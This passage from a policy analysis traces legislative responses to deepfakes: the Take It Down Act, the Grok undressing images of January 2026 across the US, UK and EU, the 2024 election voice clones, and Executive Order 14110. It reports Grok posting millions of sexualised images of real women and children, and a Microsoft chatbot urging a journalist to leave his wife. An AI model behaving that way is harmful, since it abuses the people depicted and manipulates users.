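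The Act does not give victims a right to sue, and it may have made it less certain whether victims of fake images can sue under the 2022 law. Congress wrote separate offences for real and fake images but did not add fakes to the older civil provision, so a court could infer that Congress never meant that provision to cover them. A court could also find that fakes are covered, because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the term used in the 2022 law. Morelle welcomed the Act's passage but said that victims still needed full access to the civil courts.

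### Why this bill passed

Most of the criminal language in the Take It Down Act had been ready since 2016, and Franks said the earlier bills came close to passing almost every year, so having a text ready can't explain why the act passed when it did. Industry support alone can't explain it either. Meta and Snapchat backed the act, but their trade group had backed SHIELD six years before.

The bill would not have existed without victims, since Cruz's office took up the subject because Anna Berry asked. Their testimony explains its passage less well. Francesca Mani told the same story in campaigning for Morelle's bill and later for Cruz's, and only Cruz's became law. Franks made a similar point about the decade before, when victims also spoke publicly and suffered more for it, but Congress did not act.

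Cruz could do more for a bill than Morelle could. He organised a field hearing in Texas at which both girls testified, and he became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025. His staff recruited supporters and worked to keep technology companies from opposing the bill. Gandhi credited Cruz with "an unbelievable amount of muscle". Cruz's party also controlled both chambers and the presidency by then, whereas DEFIANCE had gone to a Republican House in 2024 with a Democrat as its lead sponsor.

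Melania Trump's influence is easier to identify. The Senate had already passed the bill when she held an event for it in March 2025, so she could only have affected what happened in the House. A Cruz spokesperson said that the hardest part for such bills is getting priority and floor time, and that the House moved quickly because of her. This is plausible, and Axios also called her backing crucial. But staff have reason to praise a president's wife, and a bill with unanimous Senate support and a Republican sponsor might well have reached the House floor without her, only later.

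The other participants in the podcast disagreed about why the bill had succeeded. Conner thought it was because the bill addressed one narrow problem, had begun with support from both parties, and appealed to members of Congress, who dislike hearing that every solution has drawbacks. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology added that removing images on request is much cheaper for companies than redesigning their products, which another stalled bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, might have required. Franks found this unconvincing because SHIELD had been narrower still. She suspected that some supporters liked the removal power for its political uses. There is little evidence for that motive, but she was right that a narrow bill and sympathetic victims had not been enough before.

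The old text helped Cruz's staff by giving them an offence that lawyers had argued over for years and that state courts had examined in similar forms. This saved them work and gave opponents less to attack, but it did not bring the bill to a vote.

### Objections to the removal rule

Almost all the criticism concerned the 48-hour rule. Twelve organisations wrote to the Senate in February 2025 that the rule was probably unconstitutional. In the letter, which Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* quotes, they pointed out that the criminal offences have exceptions for consensual commercial pornography and matters of public concern, while the removal rule has neither. A platform might therefore have to take down a newsworthy picture that nobody could be prosecuted for posting.

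The law also encourages platforms to remove images. A platform that deletes a lawful image in response to a complaint has legal protection, while one that keeps an unlawful image faces enforcement by the FTC. Platforms have 48 hours to decide, and the law has no provision for the person who posted the image to object, so many platforms will presumably delete images before checking whether the complaint is valid. Copyright complaints already produce this result, even though copyright law has more safeguards. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also worried that the rule could undermine encrypted services.

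Franks's group supported the criminal offences but opposed the removal rule, although it had campaigned for victims longer than almost anyone. Franks argued that the removal rule was loosely drafted, which made it both too broad and too narrow. It could cover images that do not count as intimate under the Act's own criminal definitions, and it might not cover deepfakes at all, apparently by accident. She had a smaller complaint about the criminal part, where an exception meant for people who post pictures of themselves could also protect an abuser who appears in the picture with the victim.

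Supporters replied that the law was on firm constitutional ground. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Is on Sound Legal Footing* argued that the law's definition of an intimate image comes from existing law that courts have interpreted in dozens of cases, and that the images have little or no expressive value. This position has good support for the criminal offences. By 2022, the highest courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Texas and Vermont had all rejected free-speech challenges to state laws on non-consensual images. The Congressional Research Service attributed this partly to those laws' requirements about the offender's state of mind and their exceptions for matters such as law enforcement or public concern. But those rulings give much less support to a removal rule that depends on a complaint, with no finding about anyone's state of mind.

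A better defence of the removal rule is that victims badly needed one. Cruz personally telephoned a Snapchat executive to ask for the removal of the images of Mani, and few teenagers can get that kind of help. States also have trouble enforcing their laws against websites based elsewhere. Branum, who criticised the drafting, agreed that a right to demand removal would be extremely valuable. The Act has one modest protection against abuse, which is that anyone requesting removal must sign the request and state its basis. Copying the objection procedure from copyright law would have answered more of the criticism while keeping the 48-hour deadline for clear cases.

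Critics also distrusted the FTC as the enforcer. Some feared that Trump would use it against websites that hosted his critics. House Democrats warned that the administration had weakened the agency so much that it might not keep up with complaints. Both concerns could prove right if an understaffed FTC chose its few cases for political reasons.

### Applying the three tests

The spread of the Swift images is the triggering incident for Morelle's bill, the No AI FRAUD Act and DEFIANCE. The triggering incident for Take It Down is the Texas school case, because that case led the Berry family to approach Cruz.

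| Measure | Date: did the text exist before? | Descent: where did the provisions come from? | Use: did sponsors turn to it because of the incident? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morelle's bill | Yes, from December 2022 | Congress adopted nothing traceable to it | Yes | Ready proposal, not adopted |
| No AI FRAUD Act | Yes, by two weeks | Congress adopted nothing traceable to it | Yes | Ready proposal, not adopted |
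| DEFIANCE Act | In part | Remedies from the 2022 law, new liability for forgeries | Yes | Mixed; passed the Senate only |
| Take It Down: criminal offences | Mostly | SHIELD for real images, more recent drafts for fakes | Yes | Mostly prepared |
| Take It Down: removal rule | No | New text on a copyright model | Written for the purpose | Improvised |

Take It Down as a whole is a mixed response. The date of its offence for fakes is the least certain entry, because Franks's group had discussed such wording with members of Congress and some of it may predate October 2023. An earlier date would make the criminal part fully prepared, but the Act would still be mixed because the removal rule, one of its main provisions, appeared in neither SHIELD nor DEFIANCE.

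## The Grok images of January 2026: one incident, three governments

In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all responded, but from different starting points. The UK Parliament had already passed a relevant criminal offence, but it was not yet in force. The US Congress had a complete bill, the DEFIANCE Act. The EU had no text on the subject but was already amending the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence.

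### The incident

On December 29, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The two estimates are closer than they seem, because both put the number of images of women at about 1.8 million or a little more.

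The Center's researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period and scaled up the results, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The figure for children is therefore based on roughly 100 images, which implies a sampling error of about a fifth in either direction. Sampling error is trivial for the total, where the main uncertainty is what counts as sexualised. Many users asked for bikinis or suggestive poses, which some laws on intimate images don't cover.

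X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added further restrictions on undressing people in images on January 14, although Engadget noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still allowed this. The company had at least partly changed its product within 16 days. Indonesia and Malaysia also acted quickly, becoming the first countries to block Grok.

The day counts below start on December 29, but Grok could already do this before the scale increased that month. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would remove women's clothes in public replies on X.

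### The United States: fifteen days to the Senate, then nothing

On January 13, 15 days after the feature appeared, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent at Senator Dick Durbin's request. The bill, which would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes, had been waiting since its reintroduction in May 2025. Durbin mentioned Grok in his floor speech, according to his office's *Durbin Successfully Passes Bill To Combat Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfake Images*. Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* reported that more lawmakers had become cosponsors in the previous two weeks. This faster pace is consistent with the incident having moved the bill, but Grok probably affected the date of passage more than the outcome, since the Senate had also passed an earlier version by unanimous consent in July 2024.

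The bill sets fixed damages at $150,000, or $250,000 where the images are connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. It would also have filled a gap for victims of the Grok images, because the Take It Down Act's removal duty would not start until May. Axios noted that the act would also not cover images sent in private messages.

Advocates told Axios that they expected some movement in the House the following week. Speaker Mike Johnson told The Independent, "I'm certainly in favor of it." The House has still not voted. On December 2 it was holding the Senate's bill "at the desk", according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand. A bill held there has not gone to a committee, and the leadership can bring it directly to the floor. Fox News' *Bipartisan push to sue AI companies over deepfake images* (2026) reported that Alexandria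 Ocasio-Cortez's matching House bill went to the Judiciary Committee on May 21, 2025, and had not advanced by the following summer.

Four people working on the legislation told Politico in July that Republican leaders did not want to give Ocasio-Cortez, a possible 2028 presidential candidate, a legislative victory, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). The four are anonymous and want the bill passed, and the same committee let the 2024 version die, so ordinary neglect may partly explain the delay. Still, open opponents of the bill are hard to find. It has nearly 60 House cosponsors from both parties, and Semblen lists no current member of Congress as against it. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, called it "very important" but gave no timetable. Laurel Lee, its lead House Republican, took the claim about Republican leaders seriously enough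 to answer it, saying that Ocasio-Cortez's role should be no barrier to a vote.

In June 2024, Senator Cynthia Lummis made the only substantive criticism on record. She thought the bill was so broad that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes might face many lawsuits, but she did not block either Senate vote.

Paris Hilton, who has said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a House vote on the bill, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill the same week. If the House does not act before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill a third time. They will also need a new Republican lead in the Senate, since Lindsey Graham died in mid-2026.

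### The United Kingdom: an offence waiting for a signature

Section 138 of Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create a realistic intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. Earlier British offences covered sharing such images. The ban on requests suits chatbots well, because the user only types an instruction and the software makes the picture.

The proposal dates from September 2024, when Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to criminalise making or soliciting sexual deepfakes. The House of Lords was considering the provision by February 5, 2025. The Act received royal assent on June 19, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences*, but Parliament let ministers decide when the offence would start.

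Ministers then took no visible steps for months to bring section 138 into force. On January 5, a week into the incident, a peer followed up an answer from November by asking the government why the section was still not in force. Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026) reproduces the reply of January 19, in which the justice minister Baroness Levitt said that ministers start many criminal provisions by regulation so that they have time to manage the effects. Another justice minister, Alex Davies-Jones, had already signed the regulations on January 15, 17 days after the feature appeared. In a letter to the chair of the Commons justice committee, *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (2026), Davies-Jones referred to intense public concern about such images. The offence came into force on February 6, 39 days after the feature appeared, under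 *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026).

The law firm Wiggin's note *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) says the Grok controversy prompted ministers to bring the offence into force, and the dates support this. Ministers had left the offence out of force for almost seven months after royal assent, then acted within three weeks of the controversy starting. Criminal offences do not apply to conduct before they start, so prosecutors cannot use section 138 against anyone who had Grok undress a woman in early January. Had ministers started the offence in the autumn of 2025, it would have covered the whole episode.

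Ofcom, the communications regulator, already had powers over X under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. It opened a formal investigation of the company under the Act on January 12, one day before the Senate vote, although an investigation does not by itself require a company to do anything.

The government also used the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament, to pursue a ban on supplying "nudification" tools, software built to undress people in pictures. The idea of a ban also predated the incident. The Children's Commissioner for England had called for one in April 2025, and ministers had promised one in their strategy on violence against women and girls on December 18, eleven days before the incident began.

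### The European Union: a ban in a law about something else

The European Commission also began with an existing law. In January it opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* pointed out that the Commission could use the act against Grok because X had built it into a covered platform, but could not use it against a separate undressing app.

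In mid-January a group of Members of the European Parliament went further and called for the AI Act to prohibit nudification tools, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), which relayed Politico's reporting. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was "looking into the matter". No earlier European text seems to have contained the ban. The Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act on November 19, 2025, but to simplify and postpone its duties, and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which sets out the Parliament's position of March 2026, presents the ban as a new addition by its members. The British government had already promised a similar ban in December 2025, so the idea was available to them. A member or a campaign group may also have written an unpublished draft, which would make the response look less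 improvised.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, proposed in November, was an unusually good bill for carrying new rules on deepfakes because it had a deadline. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, and a law to postpone them was useful only if it passed before then. Michael McNamara, one of the two members steering the bill through the Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna in the law" on deepfakes and an opportunity to fill it through the omnibus.

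The Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on May 7, as the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced. The Parliament gave final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reported that the regulation was signed on July 8 and entered into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline. Companies had until December 2 to comply with the ban.

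*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording of the AI Act ban, which prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban may well not cover pictures of women in bikinis, which were a good part of what Grok produced.

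The ban, read literally, could outlaw almost any capable image generator, since a determined user can misuse most of them. The legislators therefore allowed providers to sell systems with adequate technical safeguards, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* explains. Regulators and courts will have to decide which safeguards are adequate.

The drafters added two items to the AI Act's existing list of forbidden practices. The Act already set a maximum fine for these practices of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and already had authorities to enforce the list. The ban is therefore a mixed response, because the prohibition was improvised but relied on existing penalties and enforcement.

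Some of those authorities are not well established. Ireland's AI Office, which has an important role because Meta and Google have their European headquarters there, was five months old when the ban began to apply. On the first afternoon, researchers working for Green members of the Parliament found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of such tools. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The first-day check is weak evidence of how the ban will work after a year.

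### Comparing the three

| | Earliest text | First formal act | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: DEFIANCE Act | January 2024 | Senate passage, January 13 (15 days) | None by December 5 (341 days) |
| UK: creation offence | September 2024, in Owen's bill | Start regulations, January 15 (17 days) | February 6 (39 days) |
| EU: nudification ban | Early 2026, after the incident | Parliament's position, March (about 12 weeks) | December 2 (338 days) |

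All three governments faced the same product, images and few weeks of publicity, so differences in the harm can't explain why Britain had a new offence in force within six weeks while the United States still has no new law. The comparison between the Swift images and the Texas school case was less controlled, because the victims, the publicity and the year all differed.

Much else differed between the British and American cases. Both texts were finished in December, and they differed mainly in whose approval they still needed. Britain's needed one minister's signature, whereas the DEFIANCE Act needed the votes of both chambers and the president's approval. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons also has far more control over Parliament's agenda than Durbin, a member of the Senate minority, had over the House's.

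The EU's result depended heavily on timing, because the incident coincided with the omnibus, a suitable bill that had to pass by August. Without it, the Commission would have had to propose a separate amendment and steer it through the Parliament and the member states, a process that took about three years for the original AI Act. Instead, a clause that members wrote after the incident became law, while an American bill two years older did not. This counts against the idea that improvised measures arrive too late, although few incidents will coincide with a suitable bill that must pass within months.

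The measures also differed in how hard they were to pass. The British offence applies to users, and the DEFIANCE Act would mainly expose the people who make and share the images to lawsuits. The EU's ban applies to companies, which normally makes a measure harder to adopt. But few reputable groups defend nudification sites, and the larger technology firms had good reason to want the omnibus because it delayed some of their other obligations by 16 months.

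Counting from December 29 also makes Britain look faster, because Parliament had already done the slow work of legislating by then. The creation offence took a year to go from the Lords debate of February 2025 to legal effect, while the EU took less than eleven months to go from the first calls for a ban to a ban that applied.

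## Election deepfakes: a quick ruling and laws lost in court

Two imitations of American politicians' voices caused alarm in 2024, and a prepared response was available for each. In January, New Hampshire voters received calls in a cloned voice of President Joe Biden. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1991 law covered such calls. In July, a parody video with a cloned voice of Vice President Kamala Harris spread on X. California's legislature was already considering two relevant bills, and the governor signed both within eight weeks. A federal judge ruled against both in August 2025.

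### The robocall and the 1991 law

The calls went out on January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, and told Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, was responsible for them.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids calling a home telephone with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person has consented or an exemption applies (Bagg, Fowler and Kim, 2024, *FCC Issues Declaratory Ruling Prohibiting the Use of AI-Generated Voice in Robocalls*). Congress did not define "artificial", so it was somewhat unclear whether the word covered a software copy of a real person's voice.

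On November 16, 2023, two months before the New Hampshire calls, the FCC published a notice of inquiry, a formal request for information, about AI and unwanted calls. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the FCC already suggested in the notice that the 1991 restrictions applied to AI voices. In January, 26 state attorneys general wrote in support of that reading.

FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel proposed a ruling on January 31, ten days after the calls. The commissioners adopted it on February 2, according to Fenwick's *Telemarketing in the Age of AI*. The FCC (2024) announced the unanimous decision on February 8, and it took effect immediately.

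This was possible because Congress had passed the prohibition and the means of enforcing it in 1991, so the FCC needed only a majority vote of its five commissioners. The FCC had also already collected public comments through its inquiry, and they showed wide support for its interpretation. It could probably have issued the ruling without an inquiry, but it might well have spent weeks or months collecting comments first. Without the statute, it would have had to wait for Congress.

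Robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal if callers follow the rules for other artificial voices, as *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out. The FCC exaggerated when it announced in a headline that it had made them illegal. The ruling also made little difference to the New Hampshire case, because Kramer's message was a recording and the 1991 law already covered "prerecorded" voices, however the caller had produced them. The ruling matters more for AI that talks live with whoever answers.

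The penalties took longer and came mostly under other laws. In August 2024 Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for failing to verify caller ID information properly. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a 2010 law against falsifying caller ID, because the calls had displayed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. He had argued that the suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, and that Biden was not a candidate in it.

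In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law when people sue under it. A judge could now reject the FCC's ruling and decide that a cloned voice isn't "artificial", though the ordinary meaning of the word makes that unlikely.

### Two California bills and a parody

California's AB 730, a 2019 act by Assemblymember Marc Berman, already let candidates sue people who maliciously distributed deceptive fakes of them within 60 days of an election, unless a label disclosed the manipulation. Two 2024 bills were meant to go further. Berman's AB 2655 put duties on online platforms, while Gail Pellerin's AB 2839 applied to people who distributed fakes. Both covered digital media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record, if it was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning,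 or to falsely undermine confidence in an election result.

| | AB 2655 | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Platforms with at least a million users in California | Anyone who knowingly and maliciously distributed a deceptive election communication |
| Main duty | Remove reported fakes within 72 hours, label some others, and answer each report within 36 hours | Do not distribute the material |
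| Main period | 120 days before an election, longer for labels | 120 days before an election, and 60 days after it for some material |
| Who could sue | Candidates, officials and public prosecutors, for court orders only | Also anyone who received the material, including for damages |
| Satire and parody | Exempt | Allowed with a label |
| Start date | January 1, 2025 | On signing |

On February 14, just over three weeks (24 days) after the New Hampshire calls, Berman introduced AB 2655. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), an analysis of the bill, cited the robocall as an example of the problem. The bill may therefore have been partly an improvised response to the robocall, but it had already been introduced when the Harris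 video appeared five months later, so it was a prepared response to that video.

Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted the video on July 26 with the word "parody" in its title. In it the cloned voice calls Harris "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk reposted it the same day, and it gained more than 100 million views. Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal and promised to sign a bill within weeks. This account comes from *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) by Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that represents several of the laws' challengers.

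The challengers say legislators then sped up AB 2655. The dates only weakly support this. LegiScan shows two Senate committees had approved the bill by July 2. The full Senate passed it on August 27 and the Assembly accepted the changes the next day, but the session ended on August 31, so the bill would have needed those votes by then anyway to pass.

The video may have had more influence on what the bills contained. In June, AB 2839 exempted satire and parody outright, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Elections* (2024), but the version Newsom signed required them to carry a label. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, attributes the change to coordination between legislators and Newsom's office. If the lawyers are right, legislators improvised one of the provisions that later did badly in court.

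### *Kohls v. Bonta*

Newsom signed both bills on September 17, 53 days after the video appeared, and Kohls sued within minutes. Other plaintiffs, including X, the video site Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee, later joined the litigation. On October 2 Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked almost all of AB 2839, so California could not enforce those provisions in the last month of the presidential campaign.

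AB 2655 failed because of Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble. California then agreed, in the court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), not to enforce it against any online platform, so Judge Mendez did not decide whether the law also violated free speech.

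California appealed in September 2025. In January 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The challengers replied in March, when the appeal was still undecided. If an appeals court overturns the judgment, the state's promise not to enforce the law ends, but the free-speech claims would still have to be settled.

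In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 on free-speech grounds. A law that restricts political speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling public interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that California had such an interest, and mentioned the New Hampshire robocall as evidence, but he found the law far too broad. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, required only a likelihood of harm, and let nearly anyone who saw a fake sue.

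Mendez ruled against the law even though it allowed satire that carried a label. He found that the label would often fill the whole screen, and wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also held that the law was unconstitutionally vague, since people disagree about what harms a candidate's chances. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, which Newsom had promised to outlaw.

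The ruling is weakest where it relies on fact-checking. California's expert said that political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. Mendez preferred the challengers' evidence that tools such as X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, already work at scale. That may be true months before an election, but a correction is much less useful against a fake released the night before a vote.

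The order protects only the named plaintiffs, so in principle California could still enforce AB 2839 against others, though they would certainly cite Mendez's reasoning. The state's appeal concerns only AB 2655.

### Drafting and testing

Legislators amended AB 2655 eight times, according to Plural Policy's list of versions, and their own staff had identified the main problem, so haste does not explain these defeats. The first version stated that it did not alter platforms' rights under Section 230, but legislators deleted the clause in March 2024. By July the California Senate Judiciary Committee expected a challenge based on Section 230. Berman agreed to remove the right to recover legal fees, hoping that a law offering only court orders would be safer. The committee was more optimistic about AB 2839, which it called "arguably narrowly tailored".

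Keeping the Section 230 clause in AB 2655 would have avoided a conflict with federal law only by leaving the state with almost nothing to enforce. A later California bill, SB 1142, includes a similar clause, and Reason Foundation's *California can protect against defamatory deepfakes without chilling speech* objects that the clause is hard to reconcile with the bill's heavy penalties for slow removal.

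The two bills had been through much of what Kingdon called softening. Specialists had debated them, opponents had won changes and large majorities found them acceptable. But that process tests whether a proposal can pass a legislature, and judges apply different standards, so a bill that passes may still fail in court. Legislators can also get credit for a law when the governor signs it, whatever a court does a year later, which gives them less reason to heed legal warnings.

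By contrast, courts had already ruled on the 1991 telephone law. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit upheld its restriction on artificial and prerecorded voices because the rule applied whatever the caller said. In 2020, in a case brought by political consultants who wanted to make robocalls, the Supreme Court struck down an exception for collecting government debts, which favoured calls on one subject, but left the general restriction in place. The FCC could therefore extend a rule whose constitutional limits were fairly well known. Unlike AB 2839, which depended on what a message showed and whom it might hurt, the restriction depends on how someone makes a call.

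Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could ban demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote, or false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting. It could also allow only candidates who were harmed to sue. A law on voting procedures might well cover a call like the one in New Hampshire, which implied that voting in the primary would use up a person's vote, but it would not cover Kohls's parody. The Harris video was a poor test case for the state because American law protects satire of a politician during a campaign about as strongly as it protects any speech.

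AB 2355, a more modest bill from the same session, required political committees to disclose their use of AI in advertisements. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to it. Newsom signed it on the same day as the other two bills, and Kohls's lawsuit did not challenge it. Drafters elsewhere can also learn from the ruling against AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025). Vermont's legislature included that ruling among its documents on an election-deepfake bill in January 2026.

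### The federal bills

Members of Congress had introduced bills before either incident. The REAL Political Advertisements Act, introduced in May 2023, would have required a notice on political advertisements containing AI-generated images or video. A week earlier, the Republican National Committee had released an AI-made advertisement showing imagined disasters after Biden's re-election. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and other senators introduced that September, would have banned distributing deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates.

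In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired, approved the Protect Elections Act and a labelling bill similar to the REAL Act. On July 31, five days after the Harris video appeared, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass both by unanimous consent. Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, objected, and neither bill became law. The Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act on sexual deepfakes by the same procedure eight days earlier. But rules on election advertising affect senators' own campaigns, and objecting to them on free-speech grounds carries little political risk.

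Klobuchar and her colleagues reintroduced the Protect Elections Act in 2025, again without success. In 2026 Shapanka wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were still no federal rules on AI in elections.

A federal law would avoid the conflict with Section 230 that defeated AB 2655, since Congress can make exceptions to its own statute. The First Amendment would still apply. The Protect Elections Act is narrower than AB 2839 because it exempts satire and allows only the candidate depicted in a fake to sue, but it still restricts political speech based on its content. The REAL Act's notice is probably safer because it resembles the disclosures of who paid for an advertisement, which courts have long accepted.

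## The 2023 executive order and the voluntary commitments behind it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, then the broadest federal measure on AI, on October 30, 2023. Three months earlier, seven AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models, protect them from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. In both cases, Biden's staff were reacting to ChatGPT and to fears about what might come next, rather than to a single harmful event. They based the order on legal powers dating back as far as 1950 and on proposals only a few months old.

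### Whether there was a triggering incident

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and GPT-4, a more capable model, the following March. The public worried about plagiarism and lost jobs, and a Microsoft chatbot tried to persuade a New York Times writer to leave his wife. These details come from *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a November 2023 Politico profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led work on the order.

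Officials gave two main reasons for acting, and neither was a specific event. The first was regret over social media. According to *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), Biden thought the government had been late to address social media's risks, and he told his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace." The second was concern about AI-generated fakes. Reed said Biden had seen AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard voice cloning that needed only three seconds of a person's speech. Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, which Reed said gave him more to worry about. The film is a poor explanation for the order, however, since Fortune (2023) reported that the order was months in the making.

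Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that AI had been a priority since 2021. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, instead attributes the order to ChatGPT, which had "stunned the world". Both accounts can be right, since the administration had already published a nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. After ChatGPT, Biden's science adviser demonstrated the technology in the Oval Office, and Reed began chairing a meeting of senior officials on AI, scheduled three times a week.

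ChatGPT's release counts as the triggering incident because it caused public alarm and visibly prompted the response. The start date is less certain than for a robocall. Counting from GPT-4's release would shorten the time to the order from eleven months to seven and a half. The case also fits Kingdon's view that an event holds attention when it confirms an older worry. Reed had been attacking social media companies for years, and in 2020 he co-wrote an essay that called for repealing and replacing Section 230.

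### The July 2023 commitments

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House told them to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might accept.

On July 21, about eleven weeks after the meeting, the White House announced eight promises from those four companies and Amazon, Inflection and Meta. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the announcement. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as biological or cyber threats. They would invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They would develop watermarks or other technical ways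 to identify AI-generated content. The remaining promises covered sharing information about risks, helping outsiders report flaws, publishing each system's capabilities and limits, studying risks to society, and building AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model already released. The companies had promised little about the products that caused the alarm. Eight more companies signed in September, under a revised scope that compared each new model with the same company's existing best. Apple joined in July 2024.

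Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said the administration would use every lever it had to enforce the promises but also needed legislation. Michigan Public (2023), which carried the NPR interview, noted that there was no exact plan for making companies keep their promises. Some critics called the promises toothless. Officials replied that this was what was possible in a month, which is a fair defence of moving quickly but also concedes that doing so made the promises weaker.

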